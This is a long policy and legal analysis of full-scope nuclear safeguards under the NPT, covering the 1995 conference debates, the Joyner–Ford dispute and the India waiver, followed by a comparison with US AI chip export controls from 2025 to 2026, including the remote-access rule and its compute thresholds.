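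The NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Summary Record of the 9th Meeting* (1995) records a committee dispute over the word "full-scope" in a draft that described "full-scope" IAEA safeguards as a condition of supply. On 4 May China's delegate, Wang Jun, asked when the word had been added, since the previous draft had mentioned only IAEA safeguards. Austria's delegate, Schmidt, who had proposed it, said Article III.2 itself referred to the principle of full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply, and recalled no objection when Austria had explained this.

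Russia asked to change "condition of supply" to "condition of new arrangements for supply", to make clear that the text was not retroactive. Iran proposed deleting the whole paragraph because other parts of the document already dealt with full scope. The chairman, with support from Italy, Luxembourg, Germany and Australia, urged delegates not to reopen agreed text. China said it could accept the Russian wording but would otherwise insist on square brackets around "full-scope", which mark words that delegates have not agreed. The chairman bracketed the word.

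The next day, the NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Report of Main Committee II* (1995) still contained the brackets, and the paragraph did not include Russia's amendment.

None of these delegates directly disputed Austria's interpretation of Article III.2. China complained about procedure and Iran about repetition. But China was then building a reactor in Pakistan, and Russia had inherited a 1988 Soviet agreement to build two in India, so both had a reason to avoid the Austrian wording. The Russian amendment is also hard to reconcile with Austria's interpretation, because protecting older contracts makes sense only if the requirement was new. If the treaty had obliged suppliers to require full-scope safeguards since 1970, a text agreed in 1995 could not have excused those contracts.

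Later in the meeting, Iran proposed a sentence under which, once safeguards had been strengthened, no nuclear-weapon state could deny nuclear goods for peaceful purposes to a non-nuclear-weapon member unless the IAEA had verified and established non-compliance. Indonesia supported the sentence. Seven delegations, including the United States, Italy, Sweden and South Korea, said they could not support it. The committee did agree that stronger safeguards should not hamper peaceful nuclear energy. By the end of the committee's work, the parties had agreed neither that suppliers must require full-scope safeguards nor that they must sell to every member in good standing.

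### How much weight does paragraph 12 carry?

A week later, on 11 May, the conference extended the treaty indefinitely and adopted the *Principles and Objectives for Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*. Under paragraph 12, new arrangements for supplying nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states "should require, as a necessary precondition", that the recipient accept full-scope IAEA safeguards and make internationally binding commitments not to acquire nuclear weapons. The final text included both the disputed word "full-scope" and the limit to new arrangements that Russia had wanted.

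The *Principles and Objectives* are not a treaty, but they may affect what the treaty means. The rules are in Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which courts generally apply as customary law even to older treaties. An interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. Under Article 31(3), the interpreter must also take account of two kinds of later evidence:

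- any subsequent agreement between the parties about the interpretation of the treaty or the application of its provisions;
- any subsequent practice that establishes the parties' agreement about its interpretation.

The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a decision by a conference of the parties can count as a subsequent agreement only if it expresses agreement in substance about what the treaty means. The decision need not be legally binding, but consensus on the wording of a document is not enough.

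Paragraph 12 arguably has that status. The parties adopted it without a vote on the day they made the treaty permanent, and it covers the same goods as Article III.2. The Nuclear Suppliers Group regards it as an endorsement of its own 1992 policy.

However, paragraph 12 seems more like an agreement about how suppliers ought to behave than an interpretation of what the parties had already promised in Article III.2. The parties chose "should" rather than "shall". They applied the standard only to new arrangements, whereas an interpretation of the treaty would cover existing ones too. They also asked recipients for a binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons, which Article III.2 does not mention.

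It is much better evidence that the full-scope condition is lawful, because the parties together called it a necessary precondition and can hardly claim that a supplier violates Article IV by applying it.

Fritz Schmidt's *Closing the Gaps* (2005) gave review conferences far more authority. Schmidt was an Austrian official who had chaired the Zangger Committee and was almost certainly the delegate of 1995. He called the parties the "sovereign" of the treaty and said that suppliers should consider what the parties had since declared as well as the letter of the treaty. On this view, the standard for exports in 2005 already included both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol. He argued that Article III.1 refers to the IAEA's safeguards system, that there is only one such system for NPT purposes, and that when the agency improves it, members must negotiate whatever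 new agreement the agency needs.

Article III.1 obliges states to conclude an agreement with the IAEA, and most members met that obligation with a comprehensive one. It does not clearly oblige them to conclude another whenever the agency's board approves a new model, although a system that members accepted in 1970 and could never update would be of little use. The Zangger Committee has not adopted Schmidt's standard, since the conditions in its 2026 paper remain item-specific.

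Later conferences did little to turn paragraph 12 into a legal duty. In 2010, two years after the India waiver, the parties urged that exports conform to the 1995 principles. But they only encouraged suppliers to "consider whether" a recipient had brought its IAEA safeguards obligations into force, which is much weaker than a necessary precondition. A chair's text at the 2022 conference recalled paragraph 12 in full, but the conference reached no agreement.

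### Joyner and Ford on asking for more

Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, has made the most detailed case that supplier states break the treaty. In *Why Nuclear Supplier States are in Collective Breach of the NPT*, published on Arms Control Law, he argues that they break it collectively when they deny developing countries peaceful nuclear technology through the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

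Joyner argues that a supplier should first require the buyer to be a non-nuclear-weapon party to the NPT, and then require full-scope safeguards. If the buyer meets both conditions, he thinks the supplier should sell what the buyer asks for unless IAEA inspectors have found objective evidence of a false declaration or of diversion. His example of a breach is the American refusal to share enrichment and reprocessing technology with South Korea, a member in good standing.

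*Joyner on the NSG* (2011) criticised the group's new guidelines on that technology and listed three policies from the preceding decade as unlawful. One made the Additional Protocol a condition of supply, another made supply depend on compliance with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the third would have required buyers to get their nuclear material only from an international fuel bank or enrichment centre. The objection to a compliance test is hard to reconcile with Joyner's own rule, which lets suppliers refuse a state when inspectors find that its declaration is false. They are consistent only if Joyner objects to suppliers judging compliance for themselves or acting on mere suspicion.

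Christopher Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, answered Joyner's 2011 book in a talk published by the Hudson Institute. They disagree on five points.

#### The purpose of the treaty

Joyner reads the NPT as a bargain with three equal parts: non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful use. He argues that nuclear-weapon states have neglected the last two, and that their restrictions on trade result from that neglect.

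Ford replies that American diplomats invented the phrase "three pillars" in the 1980s to draw attention away from disarmament. The 1961 UN resolution that led to the treaty was about non-proliferation, and the later mandate for the negotiations did not mention peaceful use. Ford accepts that the treaty might not exist without Articles IV and VI (Article VI covers disarmament), but argues that diplomats often include vague language so that a government that lost an argument can claim to have gained something.

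The history explains why the non-proliferation articles are more precise than the others, but it does not make Article IV merely symbolic. Article IV.1 opens by limiting how anyone may interpret the rest of the treaty, which would be strange in a purely symbolic clause.

#### The right to nuclear technology

Joyner argues that states may do anything international law does not prohibit. He concludes that members have a right to enrichment because the treaty does not ban it, and that suppliers infringe that right when they block the trade. Ford considers this the strongest part of Joyner's book but disagrees. He argues that members agreed to limit whatever right they had when they accepted the words "in conformity with Articles I and II". He adds that the text refers to producing energy but not to producing fuel, and that the other drafters rejected Mexico's proposal for a right to use nuclear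 energy "in any manner".

Ford's most important answer applies however far the right extends. It is one thing for a state to be free to do something by itself, but "quite another for others to be compelled to assist". This seems correct, because if the United States refuses to sell South Korea a centrifuge, South Korea keeps whatever legal right it has to build one. To show a breach, Joyner needs to show that there is a duty to supply, and only Article IV.2 could contain one.

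#### The duty to cooperate

Joyner reads Article IV.2 as a duty on suppliers to share peaceful nuclear technology. Joyner argues that the bargain is lopsided if suppliers can decide case by case, because the other members have given up nuclear weapons unconditionally and inspectors check that they keep the promise. Joyner criticises the US Atomic Energy Commission for telling the Senate in 1969 that Article IV would not oblige the United States to meet every request or take away its discretion over whom to help.

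The timing of that statement supports Ford's argument, because the United States made its interpretation public before the treaty entered into force, and other governments could have known of it when they joined. Ford adds that the drafters rejected attempts to include real supply rights, and that suppliers with and without nuclear weapons have consistently regarded sharing as discretionary. A nuclear-weapon state must also be able to refuse a sale to keep its promise under Article I not to help others build weapons.

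Ford shows convincingly that no member can demand a particular technology. But members also promise to facilitate the "fullest possible" exchange, and it would be hard to say that a supplier was keeping this promise if it refused all nuclear trade with a compliant member for purely commercial reasons. The most plausible interpretation is that suppliers have a general duty to cooperate, but wide discretion to refuse individual sales for genuine non-proliferation reasons.

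By that standard, requiring the Additional Protocol is probably lawful, since it serves a non-proliferation purpose and any member can sign one. President Bush's 2004 proposal to deny enrichment technology to every country without a working plant was harder to reconcile with the words "without discrimination", because a country without a plant could do nothing to qualify. The criteria the suppliers adopted in 2011 are easier to defend, since in principle any treaty member can meet them.

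#### The status of review conference texts

Joyner judges nuclear-weapon states' compliance with the treaty partly by the "13 steps" on disarmament that the parties agreed in 2000. Ford sees no evidence that the drafters of the steps thought they were writing a subsequent agreement under the Vienna Convention. He says delegates would stop agreeing to any conference texts if they believed that every one would become binding.

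The same reasoning applies to paragraph 12. A supplier that accepts Ford's view of the 13 steps should not present paragraph 12 as binding law. Anyone who accepts Joyner's view of disarmament has to give paragraph 12 similar weight, which supports the full-scope condition.

#### The consequences of a breach

According to Ford, Joyner's book suggests that the nuclear-weapon states' conduct may amount to a "material breach", which would let other members suspend the treaty in their relations with those states. Ford warns that this argument could give countries an excuse to build nuclear weapons. That is a sensible policy concern, but it does not settle the legal question. Under the Vienna Convention, a material breach must involve a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, so the answer depends on the earlier dispute over what that purpose is.

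### Fairness to members

Supporters of full scope have always argued from fairness as well as law. Before 1992, a country outside the NPT could buy a reactor from many suppliers by opening only that reactor to inspection, and could build an uninspected plutonium plant beside it without breaking any promise. A member had to open all its peaceful nuclear work to inspection and had also given up nuclear weapons.

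Austria could also use this as a legal argument. The Vienna Convention requires interpreters to consider a treaty's purpose, and an interpretation that rewards countries for staying outside a non-proliferation treaty seems to work against that purpose. But purpose helps to choose between meanings that the words can reasonably have, and "the" material cannot easily mean all the material in a country. Fairness is a very good reason for suppliers to adopt the full-scope rule, but it is a weaker reason to think they had already promised to do so.

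Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, an association of mostly developing countries, use the fairness argument to seek stricter export conditions for some states and none for others. In the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties' *Safeguards* (2025), they insist that no party transfer nuclear goods to a state outside the treaty unless that state observes both comprehensive safeguards and the treaty itself. This is stricter than the suppliers' rule of 1992, which does not require NPT membership. They want no restrictions on transfers to treaty members that already have comprehensive safeguards agreements. They also call on the nuclear-weapon states to accept full-scope safeguards themselves.

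The Non-Aligned states' position is fairly consistent. They think suppliers should require comprehensive safeguards of states outside the treaty and ask nothing further of members. But an agreement in force does not guarantee that inspectors can do their work. Iran has a comprehensive agreement, yet the IAEA does not know where more than 400 kg of its highly enriched uranium is. If suppliers could consider only whether an agreement was in force, they would have no grounds to refuse exports to Iran.

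### What the India waiver does to these arguments

If Article III.2 requires full-scope safeguards, every sale of listed nuclear goods under the India waiver violates it, because the paragraph contains no exceptions. Yet all 45 governments then in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, all of them parties to the NPT, accepted the waiver in 2008. They included Austria, whose delegate had argued in 1995 that the treaty contained the full-scope principle.

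Governments can agree to break a treaty, so the waiver does not disprove Austria's old interpretation. But the waiver makes it very hard to claim that suppliers' practice supports that interpretation. It also does not prove that the parties as a whole accept the narrower view. Those 45 governments are about a quarter of the treaty's 191 parties, and the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties still demands that everyone refrain from such sales. The parties plainly disagree, and under the Vienna Convention, practice counts most when it shows that they agree.

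If the treaty requires only item-specific safeguards, the waiver satisfies Article III.2, because supplied material and equipment must go to Indian plants under IAEA safeguards. The waiver still departs from both parts of paragraph 12, because India has not accepted full-scope safeguards or made a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

Critics can also cite Article I, in which nuclear-weapon states promise not to assist any non-nuclear-weapon state "in any way" to make nuclear weapons. They can argue that imported fuel for civilian reactors could free Indian uranium for bombs. This objection has some merit if a supplier knows that its fuel will have this effect. But on the narrower view of Article III.2, the treaty expressly allows safeguarded sales to countries outside it, and any of those countries could use imports to free its own uranium for bombs. If Article I banned sales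 for that reason, the permission would almost never apply.

The freedom to ask for more is therefore a drawback for anyone who wants a strict rule, because suppliers that require full scope as a matter of policy can also stop requiring it for a country they favour. In its own account of its history, reproduced in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, the Nuclear Suppliers Group describes full scope as "a uniform standard of supply" and then describes the exception for India. It bases that exception on steps India took voluntarily and does not claim that India met the standard.

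### Do supply conditions strengthen commitment to the treaty?

Full-scope conditions should make joining the treaty more attractive, because they remove the advantage of staying outside it. Joyner fears that the conditions suppliers have added since will have the opposite effect. Non-nuclear-weapon states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons partly in return for technology, and if suppliers continue to reduce what they provide, those states have less reason to keep that commitment.

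The Nuclear Suppliers Group answers that it has refused few NPT parties and that almost all refusals have concerned countries with unsafeguarded programmes. This is the group's own description, and it counts only formal applications, so it would miss any country that didn't apply because it expected a refusal. But if the description is roughly right, most NPT parties lose very little through the group's rules, and their complaint is mainly about who makes the rules.

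That complaint has attracted support at the United Nations. In 2021 the General Assembly adopted *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, a resolution that China promoted, by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. It adopted a second resolution under the same title on 7 December 2022 and a third on 2 December 2024.

According to a United Nations report, the 2021 resolution urged states to promote international cooperation on peaceful uses "without prejudice to their non-proliferation obligations". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) says in *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution* that the aim is to protect every UN member's right to the peaceful use of science and technology. The resolutions cover more than nuclear trade, since they also invoke other weapons treaties. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

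China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) lists 27 sponsors of the text voted on in 2021, including China, Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which all belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. This makes it difficult to treat the vote as a revolt by nuclear buyers against nuclear suppliers. The list also includes Pakistan, which is outside the NPT. China's reference to every UN member goes further than Article IV, which gives rights only to parties to the treaty, so Pakistan would benefit from the broader wording. China, Russia, Belarus and Pakistan were again among the 28 sponsors of the UN General Assembly draft in 2024.

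The 2021 vote shows that states are divided over technology controls, but it does not show a majority for abolishing the full-scope condition. The 78 states that voted in favour make up only about 40% of UN members. And the Non-Aligned states, many of which resent the suppliers' group, want the condition applied to states outside the treaty more strictly than the group applies it.

The 2026 Review Conference is also poor evidence that supply conditions are driving members away. It ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third such failure in a row. Two accounts of the failure describe disputes over Iran, and neither blames export controls. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected this language and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli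 attacks on its safeguarded plants. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, saw no consensus and did not put the text to a decision. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) also says that divisions over Iran ended the last attempts at agreement.

Observers disagree about whether the dispute over Iran was the only reason the review conference failed to agree on a text. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames deadlock over a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the nuclear-weapon states' resistance to serious talks on disarmament. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, thinks other disputes could also have blocked the text, and says that many of the treaty's usual supporters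 had become indifferent to it. In *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?* (Panda, Reif and colleagues, 2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment points to growing discord among Russia, the United States and China, but finds it reassuring that members still see the treaty as essential.

*The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) lists peaceful use, with disarmament and non-proliferation, among the subjects that still divide the parties to the treaty. But North Korea, the only state to announce that it was leaving, was resisting inspection rather than protesting about a refused sale. It first announced its withdrawal in 1993, after the IAEA demanded access to two suspect sites.

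The failed conferences affect the legal argument because review conferences are where the parties could agree on what Article III.2 requires or how far suppliers may go beyond it. The parties have not agreed on a substantive final document since 2010, and the next conference is due in 2031. Until then, the most recent texts they have jointly accepted are the 1995 text, which treats full-scope safeguards as a necessary precondition of supply, and the 2010 text, which uses the weaker language of encouragement.

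## How far do today's AI chip export conditions reach?

No American rule has required a buyer of AI chips to accept full-scope verification, which would open all its AI compute to inspection, including chips it made itself or bought elsewhere. Most of the conditions that the United States has put on AI chip exports since 2025 concern where the chips go and who uses them, though a few apply to a company's wider business. Chip sellers and data-centre operators do most of the checking, and there is no independent inspectorate like the IAEA.

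The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses dual-use exports, sets the rules. BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), roughly the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8, or 15,832.

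Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the requirement applies wherever the company operates, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A sale to a Chinese firm's German subsidiary therefore needs a licence, just as a sale to the parent does. To comply, the seller has to find out who owns the buyer, but not what other chips the buyer has.

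The table places the later measures on the ladder of scope.

| Measure | Who is checked | On what | By whom | Widest rung reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Importing countries and approved data-centre operators | Chips imported, security, and where an operator keeps its compute | BIS | Whole company |
| Guidance of May 2025 | Buyers and renters of compute | Signs of weapons or military-intelligence use | Sellers and cloud operators | Receiving facility |
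| H200 policy, January 2026 | The seller and its Chinese customer | US supply, sales volume, the customer's security, the chip's performance | The seller and an outside laboratory | Receiving facility (for the seller, all sales of the product) |
| Gulf agreements, 2025–26 | Named operators such as G42 | Security and reporting | The operators and the US government | Receiving facility |
| Draft of March 2026 (withdrawn) | Buyers, according to the size of the installation | Security and use, with investment in the US for the largest | US officials, partly by inspection | Receiving facility |
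| Rule of November 2026 (in force) | Foreign data centres and their customers | Compute supplied to companies from the listed countries | Sellers and operators | Receiving facility, or a linked group |

### Country caps and approved operators

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule a week before it left office. The rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, with easy terms for 18 allied countries and their companies. Most other countries would each have had an allocation of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A customer could have imported up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

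Data-centre operators could get more by applying for approval. A national approval let an operator build in one country, up to a limit. A universal approval, for companies from the United States and the 18 allied countries, let an operator build in most of the world if it kept at least 75% of its AI compute in those countries and no more than 7% in any other single country. An operator with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in India. American operators also had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States.

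These percentages applied to the operator's whole fleet, so the number of chips it could have in India depended on how many it had in Texas or Japan. BIS could not have checked compliance by following one shipment to one building. The regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile also required an approved operator, "to include all subsidiary and parent entities", to have no ties to the military or military-intelligence users defined in the export rules. This is the widest condition that any of the American measures places on a recipient.

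The country caps were less thorough. They limited how many chips a country could import but gave nobody the right to inspect the chips it already had. A state could therefore have used the imported chips for civilian work and kept the ones it already had for the military.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would drop the AI Diffusion rule, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule stifled innovation, was too complicated and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). The formal repeal came only in November 2026 and also ended a control on exports of model weights.

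### The guidance of May 2025

BIS replaced the abandoned rule with guidance. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that BIS told companies to treat it as a warning sign if they were supplying chips or services to a cloud operator that trains AI models for companies from China or another embargoed country. BIS was concerned that such models might serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An operator that found no sign of those uses could still rent chips to an ordinary Chinese internet company.

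BIS also asked exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a 10-megawatt site can hold roughly 7,000 of them. Smaller sites attracted less scrutiny, although a few thousand chips are enough for serious AI work.

In the same guidance, BIS presumed that Huawei had made its Ascend AI chips in violation of American export rules, so anyone using them, anywhere, risked a violation too. Crowell & Moring read this as amounting to a ban. The restriction is unusual because it covers goods that no American company sold. Foreign companies outside China that comply can't easily replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's. But BIS did not make avoiding Ascends a condition of buying American chips, and no inspector checks whether a buyer also has them.

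### H200s for China

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made some fairly powerful chips, chiefly Nvidia's H200, eligible for case-by-case review for sale to China. To be eligible, chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, applicants must also submit certifications and supporting data.

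Several of the certifications concern the seller's US business. The seller must show that US customers have enough supply, that Chinese orders won't delay theirs, and that making the chips won't take factory capacity from similar or better products for the US market. The total TPP of a product shipped to China also may not exceed 50% of the TPP of that product shipped to US customers. If Nvidia has supplied 200,000 H200s to US customers, it can ship at most 100,000 to all its Chinese customers combined.

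The nuclear rule has no condition like this. An equivalent would let a company sell reactor fuel abroad only after demand from American power stations had been met. BIS has to consider the seller's sales across a whole country to apply the limit, but that breadth protects American buyers and doesn't reveal what the Chinese customer is doing.

The terms for the Chinese customer are narrower. The customer must have adequate security and screen the people who use the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave. The laboratory can confirm that a chip is no faster than the seller says, but not whether the customer will use its H200s for online shopping and its Huawei chips for the Chinese army.

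### Investment and assurances in the Gulf

The Trump administration made its main deals with Gulf states separately. Under a framework agreed in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates promised to protect American technology from diversion and to invest in US data centres at least as large as those it builds at home. That November the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. G42 runs its American chips under its own assurance framework, the Regulated Technology Environment.

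An investment promise is a condition of supply, but it does not verify how AI is used. A government can keep the promise by building a data centre in Texas and still misuse one in Abu Dhabi. The security terms address misuse more directly, but they cover only named operators and the chips they receive, much like the bilateral safeguards in the US-Saudi nuclear agreement. A framework that G42 runs itself is also weaker evidence of compliance than an outside inspection would be.

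In July 2026 BIS eased the rules for the Emirates further. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that most shipments of advanced chips there still need a licence, but BIS presumes approval. No licence is needed if BIS has approved both the company receiving the chips and everyone who will use them. These companies must still follow the newer limits on supplying compute to Chinese customers.

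### The draft of March 2026

In March 2026 the press reported that the administration was drafting a worldwide licensing rule with stricter terms for larger installations. The tiers began at 1,000 and 200,000 chips. The possible conditions included inspections, and the largest buyers would have had to invest in the United States, much as the Emirates had promised to do.

This proposal would have come closer to nuclear safeguards in method than the other American proposals, because American officials would have visited a foreign data centre to check whether the chips were there and who was using them. But the tiers depended on the size of the installation receiving the exports, and the officials would have had no access to the buyer's other data centres.

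The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March. An administration official called it preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Three days later the department invited American-led consortia to propose complete packages of AI technology for export. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) argues that such packages can spread American security standards along with the hardware. If so, some conditions may end up in commercial contracts instead of export rules.

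### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

By 2026 Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent them in Malaysia or Thailand. In July a White House official, Michael Kratsios, alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia-equipped servers in Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. BIS's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is mainly meant to close this route.

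#### The 12 million TPP trigger

A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from the listed countries. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) makes the same calculation for Nvidia's newer B300 and gets 223 chips, or four racks of 72.

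That is less than half of the yearly allowance for small orders under the Diffusion Rule, but still a useful amount of computing power. If 757 H100s ran for a year at 40% of their peak speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second each, they would complete roughly 9 × 10²⁴ operations. This is just short of 10²⁵, the amount of training computation at which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. The trigger limits how much capacity a customer has at a time, but not how long the customer keeps it.

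The trigger depends on everything the data centre supplies to these customers, not just the chips in the new shipment. Suppose a data centre in Finland already rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company and orders 500 more for a hospital. The new chips need a licence even though the Chinese company will never use them. The operator can't avoid the rule by keeping the Chinese customer on old chips and giving the new ones to someone else. Within one data centre, the rule therefore addresses substitution, which item-specific nuclear safeguards do not.

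The rule leaves out two large sources of computing power. One is chips in the United States. A Chinese company can still rent chips in a Virginia data centre because they have never been exported, although they remain within reach of American courts and police. The other is Chinese-made chips in China, which the rule has no way of counting.

The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as the software that chooses videos for a social media feed. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption is one of the few parts of the rule that depend on what the chips compute, and an inspector could not check it by counting hardware. Katten found a contradiction, since the rule's introduction says operators serving such systems will need a licence after 90 days.

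#### Linked data centres

Operators could get around a limit on one building by spreading a customer's chips across several. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS therefore adds up the computing power at "linked data centers", meaning separate sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". A network connection is enough to link them. If an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Norway and 400 in Spain, and runs the two sites as one pool, the total of 800 is over the limit.

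As described by WilmerHale and by Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule does not add together what one customer rents from separate operators whose data centres are unlinked. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 H100s from each of ten such operators, or 7,000 in all, which is more than nine times the limit, without any of the operators needing a licence under this provision.

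BIS might object that the customer had linked the sites itself, particularly if it trained one model across all ten. That would be a fair reading of the rule's phrase "digitally-linked infrastructure". But each operator would see only its own part of the work and might not know about the other sites. A company can also run ten separate experiments, or serve a finished model from ten places, without linking the sites. BIS can notify individual companies in writing that they need a licence for particular customers, but it first has to discover the pattern.

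To add up a customer's use across all operators, BIS would need a very different system, in which every operator reported to it or to a central register, because no operator can see a customer's contracts with other operators. Such a system would check all the American computing power that a company rented abroad, which is close to the whole-company rung. It would still leave out the company's own Chinese chips and everything else in its home country.

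It is similarly unclear whether the limit applies to a data centre's customers together or separately. WilmerHale describes it as the total for all companies from the listed countries, while Katten advises operators to track the total for each customer group. If ten unrelated Chinese customers each rented 100 H100s, the data centre would need a licence under WilmerHale's reading but not under Katten's. The rule's summary refers to "companies" in the plural, which slightly favours WilmerHale's reading.

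#### The older limit of 50%

BIS also announced a broad interpretation of its 2023 rule, which requires a licence for chips supplied "for an entity" from a listed country. It now says this includes supplying a data centre where such a company is the only remote user or uses more than half of the computing power. This test has no minimum size, so if a Chinese company rents 120 of a data centre's 200 H100s, the supplier needs a licence even though the data centre's total is far below 12 million TPP.

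The two tests together make it harder to set up a small data centre for one Chinese customer, but the customer can avoid both by renting a modest share of several large data centres.

#### Changes of use after export

A chip that reached a data centre lawfully may later move from a permitted use to a prohibited one, for example when the operator takes on a new customer. BIS treats that change as a new transfer within the country, which needs its own authorisation. According to WilmerHale, the operator is responsible even if it had no part in importing the chips. American operators abroad are not exempt.

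Suppliers who ship without a licence must therefore tell the recipient that a later change of use may require one. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes this notice and suggests that operators ask whether a use that was acceptable at installation has since changed. The notice passes the duty on to the operator, but the rule does not provide for regular visits to check compliance.

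Like comprehensive safeguards, the American rule continues to apply in the future, but it covers only the chips already supplied, so a buyer can add a separate data centre full of Chinese chips without breaking any promise.

#### Customer checks

A seller must be able to show that it asked the data centre about its customers. It must obtain information on the data centre's screening, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

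The checks extend to a customer's clients. According to Holland & Knight, if a customer outside the listed countries trains AI models for a Chinese company or provides models to one, the computing power counts as supplied "for" the Chinese company. A seller in California may therefore have to know whether a data centre in Norway has a customer in Dubai with a client in Shanghai.

This long chain of information tracks only the exported chips. The customer in Dubai never has to declare the other computing power it uses. The nuclear equivalent would be asking a power station's operator for a list of everyone who bought its electricity, without asking whether the country had another reactor.

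#### Five more countries

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Exports to about 40 other countries already required one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule as restoring those earlier requirements and adding the five countries. A buyer with an American headquarters or parent doesn't need the new licence, but its supplier must send BIS monthly reports. The reports include the parties and their parents, the destination, the type and number of chips, and their TPP, according to another National Law Review (2026) article.

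When BIS considers a licence for one of the five, it looks at how well the government controls exports and whether it cooperates with American enforcement. BIS has also threatened any country that tolerates evasion of the rule with import restrictions, stricter licensing or a lower standing in the export system. So a whole state can face consequences, which is unusual in chip controls. To avoid them, Malaysia has to police American chips, but it doesn't have to accept inspection of all its AI compute.

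#### Approval of chip designers

A Chinese company that can't buy or rent Nvidia's chips might design its own and have a factory in Taiwan make them. Factories already had to presume that certain advanced chips were restricted AI chips unless they could show otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to show that a chip isn't restricted when its designer is from China or a number of other countries, including the five. It also requires a licence for a restricted AI chip, wherever the chip is going, if its designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized" under the rule.

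Holland & Knight point out that a company headquartered in Israel can't qualify as an authorised designer, because that status is open only to companies from Taiwan and two groups of favoured countries. An Israeli designer that BIS has not already approved will have trouble immediately.

Of all the provisions, this one is the most relevant to substitution between suppliers, because it limits a country's chances of getting comparable chips from a foreign factory. It works by refusing supply, whereas full-scope verification would let the company have the chips and then inspect everything it did with them. The provision also can't stop factories in China from making chips for Chinese designers.

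#### The 90-day period

A data centre that already supplied a "significant" amount of computing power to these companies must get a licence to continue within 90 days, which is by 17 February 2027 if counted from 19 November 2026. BIS will judge these applications case by case, whereas it normally presumes that it will refuse licences to sell the most powerful chips directly to the same companies. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of renting a B300 in Malaysia than of buying one.

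WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't define "significant", though BIS seems to mean the 12 million TPP limit. The rule also doesn't identify the prohibition that these licences would lift. Legal 500 adds that nobody knows what will happen to a data centre that applies in time but has no answer when the 90 days end. Companies can raise such points with BIS until 19 January 2027.

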